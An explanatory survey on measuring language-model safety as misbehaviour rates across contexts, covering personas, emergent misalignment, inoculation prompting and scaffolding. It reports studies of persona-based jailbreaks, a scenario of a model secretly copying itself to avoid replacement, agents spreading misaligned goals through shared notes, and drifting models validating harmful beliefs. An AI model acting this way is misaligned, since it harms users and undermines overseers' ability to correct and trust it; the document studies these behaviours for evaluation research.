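# Model safety behaviour as a distribution over contexts

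## Background: from a safety score to a distribution

A safety evaluation tests how often a language model does something its developer or users do not want, such as helping with a crime, deceiving the person it works for, inventing facts, or deleting files nobody asked it to touch. The result is usually one number per model. Developers publish these numbers in the documents that accompany a release, and outsiders use them to rank models.

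How often a model misbehaves depends on the character it is playing, the software around it, how hard somebody pushes it to misbehave and the setting, so a single score can't fully describe its safety. Describing safety as a distribution over contexts means giving a rate for each set of circumstances, plus weights for how often each set occurs or how much it counts. A distribution is harder to measure and compare than a score.

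### Making a point score

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each small piece of text that could come next. Software then draws a piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same input can lead to different outputs. A setting called the *sampling temperature* controls the randomness. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0, it always takes the most likely piece, a method called greedy sampling.

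The model's input is called the *prompt*. In a commercial product, the prompt usually starts with a *system prompt*, which contains instructions from the company that runs the product, followed by the conversation so far. Many products also run the model inside a *scaffold*, which is software that feeds it inputs, gives it tools such as a web browser, and turns its outputs into actions. A model inside a scaffold is called an *agent*.

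To make a point score, an evaluator fixes a list of test items, collects one or a few outputs for each, has a *grader* label each output as misbehaviour or not, and averages the labels. The grader can be a person or a rule, but is often a second language model.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give a clear example of a safety score before they criticise it. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and collected one greedy output per request from each of five open-weight models, all small by current standards. A judge model trained for the benchmark scored each output at one of five levels from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or above as harmful. The share of requests with a harmful output was 16.6% (52 requests) for Llama-3.2-1B, 1.6% (5) each for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, 1.0%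 (3) for Phi-4 and 0.3% (1) for Olmo-3-7B.

Another evaluator could have chosen different wording for the requests, or a different temperature, judge or cut-off. Weighting the 313 requests equally is also a choice, since users do not send them equally often. The number of outputs matters too, because the Llama and Qwen models that tie at 1.6% no longer tied when the same researchers drew thousands of outputs per request.

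Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes that evaluators treat their questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The average score s̄ over n questions then estimates the population's average, and for scores of 0 or 1 its standard error is √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n). For five harmful outputs in 313, this gives about 0.7 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 3%, though the formula is inaccurate with so few events. The interval accounts for random variation in which questions were drawn from that population, but not for a move to a different population. If the questions are chat requests and the model will work as an agent, adding more chat requests narrows the interval for chat, but the evaluator needs an estimate for agent work.

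### Capability and propensity

A model that never produces a working cyberattack in a test scores zero whether it is declining to produce one or is unable to. Evaluators therefore separate *capability* from *propensity*. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines the two roughly as follows: a model is capable of something if it would usually succeed when it tried, barring unfavourable conditions, and its propensities are its behavioural tendencies. For example, a model may be able to guide someone towards a bioweapon but tend not to do so.

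Propensity and capability are hard to measure separately. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a post from the start of 2024 by a team in the AISC research programme, uses honesty as its example. Suppose a new model is as honest as its predecessor but knows more. It will make fewer false statements, so its better score on a test that counts false statements will reflect greater knowledge, not greater honesty.

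The same post dates the older term, "alignment evaluation", to a December 2021 paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) set out a division that later work adopted. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, they proposed that dangerous capability evaluations would establish what harm a model could do, and alignment evaluations would establish its propensity to do it. The group, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, noted that the draft EU AI Act assessed the risk of particular uses. They agreed that this was necessary but deliberately limited their own work to the risky properties of particular models.

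The phrase "propensity evaluation" followed within months. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* finds it in an October 2023 post on the online forum LessWrong about AI companies' "responsible scaling policies". It then finds the phrase in two publications by Apollo Research, which evaluates models, from November 2023 and January 2024. Apollo defined a propensity as a system's tendency to express one behaviour over another. Its example was GPT-3.5, which usually refused harmful requests politely, even though jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) showed that it could fulfil them.

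These early definitions differed on whether an evaluation should describe the model alone or its behaviour in particular circumstances, though the difference drew little attention at the time. In July 2023 the researcher Evan Hubinger described an alignment evaluation as a test of "under what circumstances a model would actually try to do some task". Such a test produces a map from circumstances to behaviour. In its introductory guide of January 2024, Apollo instead asked whether the model "wants" to do the task, which is a fact about the model alone. The 2024 post is closer to Hubinger's definition. It suggests that a fuller propensity evaluation would weight each scenario by its likelihood and report the variance across scenarios. Where the variance was high, evaluators would split the propensity into conditional ones until each varied little. The team called the post a work in progress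 and said that they did not plan to continue it.

The word "propensity" has since entered official use. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI models obliges developers to examine sources of risk beyond capabilities, including model propensities such as a tendency to hallucinate. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues object that most propensity measures still reduce behaviour to one number, which shifts with the benchmark's mix of situations. They instead estimate an underlying trait from items they annotated for how much of the trait each one calls for. A successor, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), provides material for more such measurements and prefers "propensities" to "alignment" as more flexible and less loaded.

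### Rates, weights and two kinds of variation

Hubinger's version can be made exact. Let a *context* c be everything outside the model's weights that affects an output: system prompt, conversation so far, tools, scaffold, user, setting, and also the sampling temperature. The *misbehaviour rate* r(c) is the probability that an output in context c counts as the misbehaviour in question. If p(x | c) is the model's probability of producing output x in context c, and h(x; c) is the grader's verdict, 1 for misbehaviour and 0 otherwise, then

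r(c) = Σ p(x | c) · h(x; c), summed over all outputs x.

Angell and colleagues call the same quantity "query-risk". Its definition includes the grader, which causes problems when the behaviour is rare. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand adds about 100 false alarms per 100,000 outputs in every context. If the true rate is 8 per 100,000, nearly all of its flags are errors.

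Now let π be a *context distribution*, a set of weights π(c) that add up to 1. The overall misbehaviour rate under those weights is

R(π) = Σ π(c) · r(c), summed over all contexts c.

A point score estimates R(π) for one particular π, which puts equal weight on each test item and no weight on anything else. Other choices of π give other scores for the same model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), for instance, aims for a π that matches production traffic, the real conversations and tasks that a deployed model handles. It forecasts rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates that later occurred.

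Reading a benchmark score as a measure of a model's safety in general also requires an assumption about r. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young name two assumptions behind tests that describe a scenario and ask the model what it would do. *Scaffold-generalization* is the assumption that the model's answers carry over to its actions once it runs inside a scaffold. *Situation-generalization* is the assumption that its behaviour carries over across the real situations that matter. In the notation above, each means that r changes little between the tested contexts and the contexts of use, or changes in a way that can be predicted from the test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue against scaffold-generalization, but concede that their case is preliminary and that the question is empirically open.

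Outcomes vary for two separate reasons. Contexts differ in their rates, and repeated outputs in a single context differ from one another by chance. Statistics has an identity for this, the law of total variance, which Miller brought to model evaluations. For a context drawn at random from π and one output in it, it reads

R(1 − R) = Var[r(c)] + E[r(c)(1 − r(c))],

where E stands for the average over contexts. The left side is the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome. On the right stand the variance between contexts and the average variance within a context.

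The left side depends only on the overall rate, so it can be the same for two models that behave very differently. For example, one model might misbehave with probability 1% in every context, while another always misbehaves in 1% of contexts and never in the rest. Both have R = 1%, but the variance lies entirely within contexts for the first model and entirely between contexts for the second. An evaluator who draws contexts at random and takes one output from each gets statistically identical data from the two, and can tell them apart only by taking repeated outputs in the same context. An operator can make the second model safe by finding and blocking the bad contexts, but this fix doesn't work for the first.

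Sampling more outputs per question also reduces the variance of the score, up to a limit. Miller gives an example where the questions' rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the variance within them averages 1/6. Compared with one output per question, two outputs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of outputs can cut it by more than two thirds, because repetition doesn't reduce the variance between questions.

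The sizes of the two parts depend on the comparison. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both for more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, mostly on tests of skill such as mathematics and programming. When two models answered the same questions, chance variation in their answers usually added more noise to the difference between their scores than the choice of questions did. This finding does not transfer directly to a single model's safety score. Similar models tend to fail the same questions, so comparing them on shared questions cancels much of the variation between questions that would remain in a single model's score.

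Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove chance variation. In a true-or-false test, greedy sampling (temperature 0) rounds every probability above one half up to 1 and every probability below it down to 0. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. If they are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, it also moves the average from 2/3 to 3/4. The rounding is a more serious problem for safety, because in the same simple test a misbehaviour with a rate of one in a thousand would never be recorded.

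A model's misbehaviour rate can vary greatly even between rewordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the StrongREJECT requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. On one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million in the original wording and 0.19 in the worst of the 25 rewordings. The second figure is the maximum of 25, and estimates as small as one in a million are uncertain. Even so, a gap of five orders of magnitude between near-synonyms means that a label like "chat" covers many contexts with very different rates, and the misbehaviour rate "in chat" is already a weighted average of those rates.

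### Two invented models and four summaries

An example with invented numbers shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose evaluators measure how often two models misbehave per 100,000 turns (a turn is one model output) in ordinary chat, role-play and agent runs. The last two columns give the overall rate R(π) under two sets of weights, listed in the order chat, role-play, agent runs.

| Misbehaviour per 100,000 turns (invented) | Chat | Role-play | Agent runs | Mean at 90/8/2% | Mean at 50/10/40% |
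|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 100 | 500 | 25.2 | 214 |
| Model B | 25 | 25 | 60 | 25.7 | 39 |

For model A the first mean is 0.90 × 8 + 0.08 × 100 + 0.02 × 500 = 25.2. With 90% of use in chat, A misbehaves very slightly less often than B. When agent runs make up 40% of use, A misbehaves more than five times as often as B, even though neither model has changed.

The *mean* is the right summary for estimating the number of incidents, which is the mean multiplied by the volume of use. At the first set of weights, a million turns a day would produce about 252 incidents from A and 257 from B. But the mean does not show where they happen. Agent runs account for 100 of A's incidents and 12 of B's, and an agent with access to files and accounts can do damage that a chat reply cannot.

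An *upper quantile* shows how high the rate gets in the less favourable part of ordinary use. The 95th percentile is the rate that 95% of use, by weight, does not exceed. With the first set of weights, it is 100 for A and 25 for B, and the 99th percentile is 500 for A and 60 for B. The two models therefore differ greatly in the tail, even though their means are almost the same. But the median is 8 for A and 25 for B, so a typical user of A is better off than a typical user of B.

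An attacker chooses the context instead of landing in it by chance, so someone worried about attackers will look at the *worst case*, the highest r(c) in some stated set of contexts. Here it is 500 for A and 60 for B, whatever the weights. Someone still has to choose the set, and a longer search usually turns up something worse. Angell and colleagues give a formula for contexts that arrive at random. If F(τ) is the share of contexts with a rate no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n contexts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. If one context in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, 100 draws have a 1% chance of including such a context, and 10,000 draws have a 63% chance. A worst case is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many contexts were searched. The researchers tested the formula by using 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst rates among the other 70%, and found a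 close match. But both parts came from the same pool of requests, so the match is no evidence that the method works when the mix of contexts changes.

The *full profile* is the list of rates in the first three columns of the table. It suits readers whose use of the model differs from the evaluator's assumptions. A company that wants a model only for agent runs can ignore both means and compare the agent rates, 500 and 60. The drawback is that each rate needs its own sample of outputs, and 10,000 turns of chat with model A would yield only 0.8 incidents on average, with a chance of about 45% of seeing none. Dividing contexts more finely multiplies the number of outputs needed.

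Profiles also show when the weights can be ignored. If one model has the lower rate in every context, it has the lower mean under every π, so the ranking does not depend on the weights. If the profiles cross, as they do here, each model has the lower mean under some weights. The ranking can reverse at weights very close to those an evaluator chose. With role-play at 8% of use, A and B swap ranks once agent runs exceed about 2.1%, just above the 2% in the table.

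More data would not help much with that. By Miller's formula for the standard error, an evaluator drawing turns at random with the 90/8/2 weights would need roughly 78 million graded turns from each model before a gap of 0.5 per 100,000 was statistically significant at the 5% level. With the 50/10/40 weights, a few thousand would be enough. Even a perfectly precise estimate at 90/8/2 would give the wrong ranking for a customer who uses the models at 50/10/40.

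It is natural to call B the safer model, and many readers of the table will feel that A has something wrong with it that light use merely hides. The dependence on context raises two questions. The first is whether that feeling has a basis. A sentence like "model A is disposed to deceive" doesn't specify how contexts are weighted. It may describe something in A that holds across contexts, or it may be a claim about A under some π that the speaker has left out. The second question is which contexts evaluators should sample, since nobody can test them all.

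## Persona: the character a model is playing

The invented Model A misbehaved far more often in role-play than in ordinary chat, and the gap can be much larger in real models. A *persona* is the character a model enacts, whether by default, because a prompt asks for it, or because a long conversation has led to it. Whatever selects the persona is part of the context c, so the definitions above already cover it. We discuss personas separately because a change of persona can affect how often many kinds of misbehaviour occur at once.

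### How one set of weights can behave as many characters

Developers make a chat model in two stages. In *pre-training*, they train it on books, news articles, code and forum threads to predict how documents continue. How a text continues depends on who is speaking, so good prediction requires some model of the speaker. If a man in a story has to decide whether to recommend a former colleague for a job he secretly wants himself, a plausible next sentence has to fit what each of them wants and knows. After pre-training, the same weights can continue a politician's speech or a villain's monologue, depending on the text so far.

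At this stage developers call the model a *base model*, and it can already serve as a crude assistant if someone writes the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. The model then predicts the assistant's next line. The 2021 paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* did this by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. In *post-training*, developers adjust the model's weights so that the assistant's lines are more often helpful, accurate and harmless. This makes one character, usually called the Assistant, much more probable than the other characters the model could play.

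Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at Anthropic, named this account in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They propose that post-training picks out and refines one of the characters learned in pre-training, and that this character's traits largely explain how the finished assistant behaves. They credit the idea to Andreas (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), Hubinger and colleagues (2023), Shanahan and colleagues (2023), Byrnes (2024) and nostalgebraist (2025).

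With some simplification, the idea fits the notation of misbehaviour rates. Let w_k(c) be the probability that the model enacts persona k in context c, and r_k(c) the rate at which that persona misbehaves there. Then

r(c) = Σ w_k(c) · r_k(c), summed over all personas k.

Post-training can lower r(c) by making the Assistant better behaved or by making other characters less likely to appear. A test in ordinary chat, where the Assistant's weight is close to 1, measures almost only the Assistant's own rate. It gives little information about how easily a different context would bring out another character, or how that character would behave.

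### Evidence from training

Training a model on one narrow fault can change its behaviour broadly. In 2025 Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* models, or trained them further, on a small set of answers that contained insecure code. The models then also expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational.

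Marks and colleagues explain the result by asking what sort of character would write such code. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is probably not a competent and ethical assistant, and may well be malicious. Training on the code therefore makes the model more likely to play a malicious character, who also says malicious things about other subjects.

Bayes' rule shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the model initially assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious and 99% to its being honest, and that a malicious coder writes insecure code in half of all answers, while an honest one does so by mistake in 1%. After one insecure answer, the probability of malice is 0.005/(0.005 + 0.0099), or about 34%. After two, it is about 96%. If the user in the training example asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson, an honest coder and a malicious one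 would both comply. The answer is then almost no evidence of which of them wrote it, and the probability stays near 1%. These numbers are invented, and Marks and colleagues think that treating fine-tuning as pure Bayesian updating is somewhat too strong, but the calculation explains why nearly identical training data can have opposite effects.

Developers use this in *inoculation prompting*. In the training prompts, they instruct the model to produce the unwanted behaviour, then they remove that instruction when the model goes into use. Two groups published the method in 2025, and developers have since used it when post-training frontier models.

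Inoculation can leave some misbehaviour in particular contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tested it alongside two other remedies: mixing harmless examples into the bad data, and fine-tuning on harmless examples afterwards. Some of the treated models showed 0% misalignment on standard evaluations but misbehaved when the prompt contained cues that resembled the bad training examples. After inoculation, the cue could be a harmless system prompt or even one that asked for the opposite behaviour. The remedies still often removed the misbehaviour that needed no cue and lowered the rate when a cue was present. The experiments were small and artificial, but they produced real examples of a model that misbehaves in a few contexts and never in the rest, and a standard test set can miss those few contexts entirely.

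A follow-up, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), examined why some cues are stronger than others by comparing the models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour produced activations closer to those of the original training prompt. This similarity predicted a cue's strength better than similarity in wording did. An evaluator with access to a model's activations might therefore be able to search for contexts that bring out bad behaviour instead of waiting to come across them.

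Studies of activations also support the claim that post-training reuses characters from pre-training. Wang and colleagues found a feature (a recurring pattern of activations) in GPT-4o that became more active in versions with emergent misalignment. Artificially strengthening it produced more misaligned behaviour, and suppressing it produced less. The same feature was active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pre-training documents. Marks and colleagues caution that features carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those post-training creates, in which case the published findings would overstate how much carries over.

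### Whether anything beyond the persona acts

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains. On one extreme view, which people in the field illustrate with an alien monster called a shoggoth wearing a friendly mask, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the simulated character. An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching characters. For example, training a model to keep users engaged might produce one that changes persona whenever a user seems bored, even though none of the personas aims at engagement.

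One experiment shows why the question is hard to settle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an unfinished message in which a user offers it a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads and a request for help with mass poisoning if it lands tails, stopping just before the result. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In many variants, it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected text written in the user's voice. This could fit the shoggoth view, because the network itself may have acquired the preferences, but it could also fit the operating-system view, because the Assistant's traits may have carried over to the other characters.

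Which character a model is playing affects how far a measured rate carries over to new contexts. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a well-informed model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who knows the results and lies about them. Or it might switch, for that subject only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who answers honestly. A test about the Olympics would give the same result in both cases, but only the lying character would be a reason to worry that the model might lie about other things too.

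### Changing only the persona

Some experiments hold the model and the questions fixed and vary only the character. Psychologists often describe personality using the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, wrote system prompts that set these traits high, medium or low. The prompt for low conscientiousness told the model to answer as someone "extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy" and "extremely careless", among other things. They compared benchmark scores under these prompts with scores under a neutral prompt.

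Prompting GPT-4.1, Llama-3-70B and Llama-4-Maverick to show low conscientiousness lowered their scores on safety tasks by 20 to 40 percentage points. It also substantially lowered their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so much of the safety drop may come from the models answering everything carelessly. Fitz and colleagues conclude that personality can shift safety scores this far with capability "largely intact", but another of their results supports this better. A prompt that combined low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism lowered scores on a test of everyday moral judgement by 26.4 points for GPT-4.1 and 22.0 for Llama-3-70B, while MMLU scores fell by less than 3 points. It is puzzling that low conscientiousness lowered MMLU scores substantially on its own but hardly at all when combined with the other traits. The exact wording of the prompts may be responsible,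 and the researchers acknowledge that small changes to a prompt can change scores greatly.

The experiment shows that benchmark scores depend heavily on persona, but it is weaker evidence about how persona affects harmful actions. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and a model that picks the immoral option while playing an irresponsible person has followed its instructions without harming anyone. One benchmark, WMDP, measures knowledge useful for building weapons, so a lower score there is hardly a loss of safety.

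Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured harmful answers more directly. They took 1,100 jailbreaks from an existing set, each pairing a harmful question with a prompt for a persona likely to comply, such as an extremist who promotes violence. Across Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, between 65.3% and 88.5% of the answers were harmful. Without the persona prompts, the range was 0.5% to 4.5%. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

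Those jailbreaks use personas chosen for their effect, so the figures come close to a worst case. Lu and colleagues also tried a broader set of 275 roles on Qwen, including harmless ones. In the first turn the model took on a role and answered an unrelated question, and in the second it received a harmful request. To measure how far each role had moved the model from its default, they used a direction in its activations called the *Assistant Axis*, which is the difference between the average activations of the default Assistant and those of the other characters. Roles further from the Assistant tended to give more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance was only part of the explanation, since the demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role even though both lay about equally far from the Assistant.

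Many persona prompts have much smaller effects. According to *Consistent but Biased* (2026), earlier work found that the story around a task explained several times more of the variation in behaviour than the assigned persona did. The persona effects that held up across stories came from descriptions whose wording corresponded to particular actions. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test based on the board game Ludo, instructions such as "play cautiously" had weak and unreliable effects, and the strongest effects came from a "greedy" persona with the concrete goal of advancing towards home. Anthropic's Haiku model became more aggressive when instructed to play safely, capturing pieces in 88% of the relevant situations instead of 66%. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a cautious-sounding system prompt will make a model behave cautiously.

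### Drift in long conversations

A model's persona can also change without any instruction. Researchers call this *persona drift*, and they use the term for movement in two directions. The first is away from a persona that somebody assigned to the model. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that this can happen within eight rounds of conversation, and that models gradually stop following a user's constraints and return to their default behaviour. This drift makes a model less safe if the assigned persona was careful, but safer if the persona was a criminal.

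A model can also drift away from the default Assistant. Lu and colleagues had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The three target models' activations stayed within the Assistant's normal range in coding and writing help, but moved well outside it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened whichever model played the user.

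In individual conversations, harmful replies accompanied the drift. Qwen told a user whose beliefs worried their family that the user was "touching the edges of something real", and Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. These cases show that such replies can occur, but not how often they occur in therapy-like conversations. The correlation between distance and harm came from explicit role prompts, so it may not hold for a character that emerges gradually. The users were simulated, and the three models were much less capable than frontier models and ran without step-by-step reasoning.

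Lu and colleagues found that a user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the Assistant Axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The word "drift" may therefore be misleading, because it suggests gradual change. Practical questions tended to move the model back toward the Assistant persona. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of inside information and answered several unethical requests. After a series of ordinary requests for explanation, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated samples.

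Long coding sessions show a similar pattern. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, the longest with 2,484 user turns. They copied each session at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and discarded the copy. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

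When one session was tested on 23 models, the real history lowered the score by at least 0.30 for 17 of them. Claude had produced that history, so other companies' models were continuing a transcript that was not their own. Across all 57 sessions, the shift had appeared by a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. It hardly changed when the software compressed the history to save space. An evaluator who wants to include the history's effect may therefore need only a short stretch of real work before each test item, rather than thousands of steps.

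The size of the shift is uncertain. The main judge gave an average of 0.165 points across the 57 sessions, but five judges from different model families gave results that differed even in direction. The ranking of models was more stable. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing. More importantly for safety, Ding and colleagues measured tone and stated preferences, such as a favourite programming language, not misbehaviour. Their results therefore do not establish that models become more dangerous in long sessions.

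### Can the default persona carry a safety claim?

A developer who reads the evidence favourably can base a safety claim on the Assistant, the model's default persona. Lu and colleagues found it stable in coding and writing. Practical requests tend to restore it, and many persona prompts barely change what a model does. Someone who tells a model to play a villain has chosen the result, and the villain's answers are arguably a performance, which makes them a possible "mimicker", in philosophers' terms, of a real disposition. On this reading, evaluators should measure the default persona carefully and treat the use of other personas as misuse.

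On a stricter reading, a safety claim has to cover every persona that users, operators or long use can bring about. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises nostalgebraist's argument that the Assistant began as a fictional character nobody had fully defined, and that the model fills the gaps with whatever patterns it finds in its training data. If so, the "default persona" may not be one stable thing even before anyone tries to change it, which supports the stricter reading.

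Based on the jailbreak figures, persona prompts can account for half of all harmful answers even when they accompany only a small share of harmful requests. If the rate of harmful answers is 0.5% for plain requests and 88.5% for requests with one of those persona prompts, that share is about 0.6%. With rates of 4.5% and 65.3%, it is about 6.4%. Lu and colleagues reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% by preventing activations from moving too far from the Assistant, with no loss on four capability benchmarks. A reduction of that size would still leave a 65% rate above 26%.

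The favourable reading may be good enough for a narrow product. A company that offers only coding help, controls the system prompt and blocks known jailbreaks can argue that other personas will rarely appear. That argument is much weaker for a companion app, where emotional conversations are the normal use.

Both readings usually take the mix of contexts as given, but this assumption may not hold if traits can spread during deployment. One session's output can become another's input through shared files, stored notes or public posts, so a persona that appears once in a rare context can help create more contexts that bring it out. This may have happened in public when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X for a period. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which agents in separate evaluation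 runs at OpenAI left notes that later agents read and built on. In the paper's own experiments, a misaligned goal given to one agent passed to later agents that had no such goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the goal, and in 18% when the prompt described only values.

Suppose each affected session passes the trait on to an average of m later ones. If m is below 1, a single original case leads on average to 1/(1 − m) affected sessions in total, which is 2 for m = 0.5 and 10 for m = 0.9. If m is above 1, the expected number keeps growing until something stops it. A test before release could measure every r(c) correctly and still underestimate the number of incidents, because the weights π would change after release. The value of m depends on the model, the software and what agents share.

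Serious spread seems unlikely with current models. Deliberate spread would take planning, reliability and stealth that they mostly lack, and people would probably notice a crude attempt. Nothing of the kind happened in earlier releases either, but that record becomes less reassuring as models become more capable and agents share more memory. A developer who relies on the default persona would therefore have to keep measuring it during deployment, in sessions that begin with notes and files from earlier sessions.

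## Scaffolding and answer format

Notes and files from earlier sessions reach a model only because a scaffold puts them into its input. But many published safety scores come from *direct* calls, in which an evaluator sends the model a single question without a scaffold and grades the reply.

### From answering a question to being in the situation

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe four differences between a model that answers a question about a situation and an agent that is in it. The agent's inputs are longer and messier, and it must often work out the important facts for itself. Its outputs are commands it can combine freely, whereas a questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made answers. It interacts with its surroundings over many steps, so a harmful plan can consist of actions that each look harmless. Its intermediate processing also differs, because the scaffold prompts it to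 plan, divide up tasks and consult stored notes.

They illustrate the first difference with a model that could copy itself to avoid replacement. In the questionnaire version, the model reads a few short paragraphs saying that it works inside an AI company, that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow, and that it could secretly copy itself. It then has to answer whether it will. In the agent version, the input is a raw workplace feed: colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about tomorrow's switch to a new model, and a folder with instructions for updating deployed models. Nothing in the feed mentions copying. An agent would have to realise that the email was about its own replacement, think of copying itself, and then find the commands to do it. A model might therefore answer "yes" to the questionnaire but never think of copying itself at work,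 or answer "no" and still do it if the occasion arose.

The underlying issue is what psychologists call *construct validity*, whether a test measures what its users take it to measure. To validate an extraversion questionnaire, for example, a psychologist has to show that people with high scores also behave in a more extraverted way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that safety questionnaires lack such evidence, even though their users rely on two kinds of generalization. The first is scaffold-generalization, in which answers carry over to actions inside a scaffold, and the second is situation-generalization, in which behaviour carries over from one real situation to another.

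The evidence they cite against scaffold-generalization varies in strength. They point out that models change their answers when a question is reworded, so the answers cannot all be correct predictions of what the model would do. But an agent's actions may depend just as much on wording, in which case a single agent test would have the same weakness. They also cite a scaffold that raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%, which is evidence about capability, not propensity. The most relevant studies they cite found that models often carried out harmful requests as agents after refusing them in chat, without any jailbreak. Training may be part of the reason, because developers mostly teach models good behaviour by comparing short text replies, which resemble questionnaire answers far more than agent work.

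### The same questions through three scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put the same questions to the same models with and without scaffolds. The October 2026 revision covers 60,112 graded answers from February 2026 versions of six models. Gringras *pre-registered* the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data so that nobody could choose the analysis afterwards to suit the results. The paper lists the sycophancy questions and the Mistral model as later additions.

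There were four benchmarks:

- BBQ has short passages about people from different social groups, with questions that invite a stereotyped answer. In half of them, the right answer is that the passage doesn't say.
- TruthfulQA has questions that many people answer with a common misconception.
- The sycophancy questions ask for an opinion after the user has revealed their own, and a model passes by not simply agreeing.
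- XSTest and OR-Bench together supplied 125 harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and 375 harmless ones that it might refuse by mistake.

Gringras compared direct calls with three common types of scaffold. In *ReAct*, the model repeatedly reasons, uses a tool and reads the result. In the *multi-agent* scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, which the first may then revise. In *map-reduce*, the model splits the task into sub-questions, separate calls (workers) answer them, and a final call (the reducer) combines the results.

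With all four benchmarks pooled, models answered safely 75.9% of the time in direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. The map-reduce drop of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1) amounts to one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The drops with ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were statistically significant but within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter.

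Results differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. The table shows the change in each model's share of safe answers from direct calls, in percentage points. The last column covers only the sycophancy questions.

| Model | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
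| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | no valid data |

On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Opus 4.6 much more likely to agree with the user and Llama 4 much less likely. The average change across the five models was only 0.4 points.

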